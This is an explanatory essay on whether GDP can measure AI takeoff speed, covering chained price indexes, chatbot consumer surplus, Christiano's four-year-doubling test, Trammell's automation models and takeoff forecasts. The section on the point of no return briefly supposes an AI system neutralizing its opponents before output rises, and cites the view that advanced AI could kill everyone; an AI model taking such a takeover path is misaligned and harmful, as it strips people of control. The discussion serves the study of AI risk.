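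Old catalogs provide another way to adjust for quality. Two MIT scholars used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogs and estimated that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold by existing price indexes, according to City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026). Their estimate, which excludes services, is nearly four times the existing one. The gap between the two is especially wide before the Second World War, long before the electronics that Wentworth had in mind.

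The GDP-B team has since studied AI chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated that American users gained $172 billion a year from them as of March 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Vendors' consumer revenue in 2025 was only about $14 billion worldwide. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026. That is roughly 0.6% of US GDP, and the official figure leaves out nearly all of it.

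A minority of users account for most of that value. In March, users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month, but the median user wanted about $11. Twelve percent refused even $500, the highest offer. If every user had valued chatbots as the median user did, the total would have been about $16 billion. The questions were also hypothetical, unlike those about Facebook.

GDP-B counts the consumer surplus that GDP misses, and Trammell agreed that a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of new goods as economists usually describe it. But it doesn't address the shrinking weight of goods that become cheaper. A trillionfold fall in the price of a transistor would affect GDP-B only to the extent that people valued the resulting products.

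### The value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, used the value of a statistical life (VSL), rather than a sum of goods, to estimate how much better life has become. The VSL is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more person in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million.

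A person who dies loses all the utility that the rest of their life would have brought. The VSL expresses that loss in dollars, so it equals remaining lifetime utility divided by the utility of one extra dollar of spending. Nobody can observe the utility of an extra dollar, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar gives up spending now for more spending later, with interest. If people are content with how much they save, the utility of an extra dollar must be falling each year by the interest rate minus their rate of impatience, which is the rate at which they discount the future. Therefore:

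Growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + rate of impatience − interest rate

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones calculated that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States grew by 6.0% a year from 1940 to 2024. With impatience at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the VSL gave about a fivefold rise. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling. Their calculation uses no price index, because the VSL and the interest rate can both be nominal.

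The result is sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. The VSL could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the quality of life. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell suggested that people may have stopped believing in heaven or come to overestimate the dangers of some jobs.

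The timing of the gain in the sevenfold estimate also fits poorly with Wentworth's argument. All of it came before 1980, and lifetime utility then fell by 0.5% a year through the decades that brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. This pattern probably has more to do with the data than with computers. The figures up to 1980 come from a single study of young men's wages, while the 2024 figure is one the US Department of Transportation uses, and Trammell himself doubted that much could be learned from joining the two.

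In principle, the method captures more of the missed surplus than GDP-B does, because anything that makes life more worth living should raise the VSL, whether or not it has a price. It also doesn't weight goods by spending, so a good doesn't lose weight as its share of spending falls. But it measures only what people gain from their lives, so it can't show how far technology has advanced either.

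## What follows for defining AI takeoff by doublings of output

In his February 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano proposed calling AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally lies inside a four-year period in which output also doubles.

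Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the world's current rate, output takes 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy. Christiano contrasted a slow takeoff with a fast one, in which growth jumps from ordinary rates to a doubling within a year.

He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expected people to build AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% growth a year some years before they built AI powerful enough for 100%. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

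Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be faster than historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked this against estimates of past world output. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. There were no later cases. For most of that history, output grew mainly because there were more people, as Trammell notes, so changes in relative prices probably mattered little. Modern growth comes largely from new kinds of goods, so the choice of prices matters much more.

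Wentworth was attacking the use of smooth past growth as evidence about AI. His post never mentions Christiano's test, but later readers used his argument against definitions and forecasts based on output. A forum commenter had already raised the problem with Christiano's definition. The commenter imagined AI making half of the goods in the statisticians' basket far cheaper and the other half only slightly cheaper, and argued that measured output would hardly depend on whether the first half became 10 times or 10,000 times cheaper, though the world would be much stranger in the second case.

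If a $100 basket has two halves that cost $50 each, and only the first half's price changes, the basket's price drops to $55 when that half's price falls tenfold and to about $50 when it falls 10,000-fold. The same $100 then buys 1.8 or 2.0 baskets. This assumes that people always consume the two halves in the same proportions. If they kept spending half their money on the cheaper goods, and the price fell gradually, chained output would rise about threefold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The objection therefore depends on the same condition as Wentworth's argument, an elasticity below 1.

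### Sudden and gradual jumps

Wentworth predicted that real GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI. With chained GDP, whether it does depends on how suddenly the jump comes. Suppose AI goods always make up 5% of spending, their quantity rises 100-fold while their price falls to a hundredth of what it was, and nothing else in the economy changes.

At the old prices, output grows by a factor of 0.95 + (0.05 × 100) = 5.95. At the new prices, it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 ÷ 100) = 1.05. If the change happens in one annual step, the Fisher index is 2.5. If it happens in four equal annual steps, the quantity of AI goods rises 3.16-fold each year and real GDP rises 7.1% a year, or by a factor of 1.32 over the four years.

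| Method | Growth factor of real GDP |
|---|---|
| Fixed prices from before the jump | 5.95 |
| Fixed prices from after the jump | 1.05 |
| Fisher index, one annual step | 2.50 |
| Fisher index, four equal annual steps | 1.32 |

The same advance counts as a one-year doubling if it's sudden but never as a doubling if it's gradual. The second row shows Wentworth's smooth curve, with a hundredfold rise in AI output adding only 5% to GDP, but countries that use chaining don't calculate GDP that way. For chained GDP to double in four equal annual steps, the quantity of AI goods would have to rise about 4,200-fold.

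The one-year doubling is partly an artifact of comparing whole years. If the jump happened in four equal quarterly steps, and statisticians chained the quarters, GDP would again rise by a factor of 1.32. With ever shorter steps, the factor would fall toward 1.26. In a sudden jump, the result of Christiano's test could depend on how often a statistical office updates its weights.

The calculation also assumes that people were already buying AI goods before the jump. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gave the example of a new pill that adds thirty healthy years to a person's life. Like the gadget launched at $40, a pill that was cheap from the start would add much less to GDP than one that slowly became cheaper. It might even reduce GDP by putting much of the health care industry out of business. The commenter concluded that GDP growth has slow takeoff "built in as an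 assumption". That is too strong as a general rule, because a sudden fall in the price of an existing product exaggerates growth.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

Christiano's test can also give a surprising answer for reasons unrelated to prices. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* pointed out that AI could improve steadily yet have little effect on total output until just before it transformed the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, worked out when this would happen.

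Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as humans to producing three times as much, since the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced only 1/81 as much as humans. Over those four years the total rose from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff barely counts as slow.

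If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces an eighth as much as humans. Apart from ordinary growth, total output has risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output has grown at a constant rate.

Christiano thought AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the reply, but he expected takeoff to be slower than that might suggest, partly because humans and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, and partly because faster AI research still needs computers that take time to build. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when he proposed the test, with most of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary.

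He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others, depending on how they value AI research relative to other mental work. This isn't an issue if AI and human labor are perfect substitutes, because the same kind of work must then sell for the same price whoever does it. But if AI systems mostly do AI research while people do other jobs, measuring total output requires choosing a relative value for the two. Small differences in that value matter because so many scenarios lie near the boundary between fast and slow takeoff.

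In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano suggested looking at AI's own economic impact before it becomes powerful enough to double output every year. On the slow-takeoff view, AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Using revenue avoids having to decide how to weight AI in total output, since revenue is what customers pay. But revenue can fall when competition makes AI cheaper, even if people use much more of it.

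### Growth after full automation

In 2025 Trammell described an economy in which AI automates all production and real GDP growth ends up lower than it was before. There are two goods. People value the first less and less as they get more of it, so that one more unit is worth half as much whenever the quantity doubles. One more unit of the second good is always worth the same. The economy goes through three stages:

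1. Only the first good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year.
2. A new technology automates production and makes the second good possible. For 14 years, productivity at making both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the first good, so all the new capacity goes into the second. They end up with 1 unit of the first good and about 66 of the second.
3. Productivity at making the first good now grows by 100% a year, but productivity at making the second stops growing. The first good's price falls as fast as its quantity rises, so it stays at 1/67 of spending. Real GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year.

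If nobody had invented the second good, growth in the last stage would have been 100% a year and everyone would have been worse off. The economy in the example still passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Output doubles every two to three years in the second stage, so there is a complete four-year doubling, and output never doubles within one year. An observer who saw only the last stage could easily conclude that little was changing.

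Trammell extended the idea in August 2026 with an economy that keeps inventing goods, each of which eventually becomes free and unlimited. People spend nothing on the goods that are already free, and the newest ones are still too expensive for anyone to buy, so all spending goes to the goods in between. Real GDP grows at a constant rate even though the output of one good after another becomes infinite. Trammell illustrated this with books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead. The example explains why growth might not accelerate, but it doesn't imply that growth would be slow, since the constant rate in it is 400% a year.

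There is also a simple argument that full automation would make measured growth explode. Suppose robots can make everything, including more robots, and each robot can build A robots in a year. If society devotes a fraction s of its robots' work to building more robots, the number of robots and real GDP both grow at an annual rate of s × A. If A is 1 and s is 20%, both grow 20% a year without any new technology. Better technology would raise A, possibly by a huge amount. Trammell observed that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and took this as a lower limit on how fast robots could eventually reproduce.

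This would put growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate, which he considered a natural central case if AI automates everything. He found the argument powerful, but it assumes that as people got richer, they would keep dividing their spending among goods in the same way. After 25 years at 30% growth, real GDP would be roughly a thousand times larger, and Trammell said he had no idea how much people would then care about new kinds of goods compared with more of the old ones.

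He also gave a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply would permanently hold back growth before it had risen more than tenfold. His candidates included natural beaches, historical artifacts, flight paths for private jets and the human touch, which are similar to Wentworth's old masters. Some of these limits depend on what people are allowed to sell. For example, a ban on renting out beaches would take them out of GDP and could let measured growth explode, though it would make people worse off.

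In the other two-thirds of cases, Trammell thought there was a one-in-four chance that growth would peak at no more than ten times today's rate. Adding the two gives ⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½.

If the world economy now grows by 3% a year, ten times that is 30%, which doubles output in about 2.6 years. Trammell's estimate therefore implies at least an even chance that there is never a sustained period in which output doubles every year. His peak rate has to last for at least a tenfold rise in output, so output could still double in a single exceptional year. The estimate doesn't settle how likely a four-year doubling is, because that requires 19% growth, which falls within the lower half of his distribution. If growth peaked below 19%, neither doubling would occur and Christiano's test would have no result, even if AI had changed the world greatly.

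### The point of no return

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that what matters for AI risk is when people lose most of their ability to reduce it, which it calls the point of no return. This objection to using GDP would apply even if economists could measure output perfectly, because an AI system might become able to neutralize its opponents well before companies had deployed AI widely enough to raise world output.

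Kokotajlo's historical comparison was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter argued that growth of 0.14% a year was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that his own figures for world output seemed to contradict this, and that the point of no return had come before 1700 in any case.

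According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier ones, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. He also objected to the colonial comparison. Kokotajlo took that objection seriously but didn't change his mind on the main point. He preferred to define a slow takeoff by the conditions that matter before the point of no return, such as how much warning people get, how well they understand the risks and how many groups have powerful AI.

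Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people solve alignment first, made a more extreme prediction when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, since an AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. Wentworth expected a smooth GDP curve because of how statisticians weight prices, but Yudkowsky thought production itself wouldn't accelerate, so a better price index wouldn't change the curve.

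### Forecasts and a bet

About five weeks after Christiano published his test, the forecasting site Metaculus turned it into a question. In April 2025, the 221 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come first, and the figure was the same that October. By then, forecasters on a question from WilliamKiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050, up from 34% on Metaculus in December 2024. A yes on Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling, so the two October figures are consistent only if forecasters expected some doublings after 2050 or ignored futures with neither kind of doubling.

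Another question, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, bears on Kokotajlo's worry about timing. In July 2026, its forecasters estimated that world real GDP would first rise 25% above its highest previous annual level about 3.35 years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If they're right, people will have to deal with such systems for several years before growth reaches that rate.

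In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet favors them if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

The bettors use BEA's chained quarterly figures and compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also specify that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

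The 15% threshold is lower than the 19% a year needed for a four-year doubling, and growth has to reach it for only one year. Whether it does could still depend heavily on AI's share of spending. If AI goods made up a constant 5% of spending and the rest of output per person didn't grow, the quantity of AI goods would have to rise about fourteenfold that year, in four equal quarterly steps. If they made up 10%, a fourfold rise would be enough.

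If US growth stays near its 2001–2021 average of 2.1% a year, Moll and Ho will win. But ordinary growth in the meantime is poor evidence about takeoff speed because, as Christiano noted, both sides of the argument expect AI to have a large effect on total output only shortly before growth becomes explosive.
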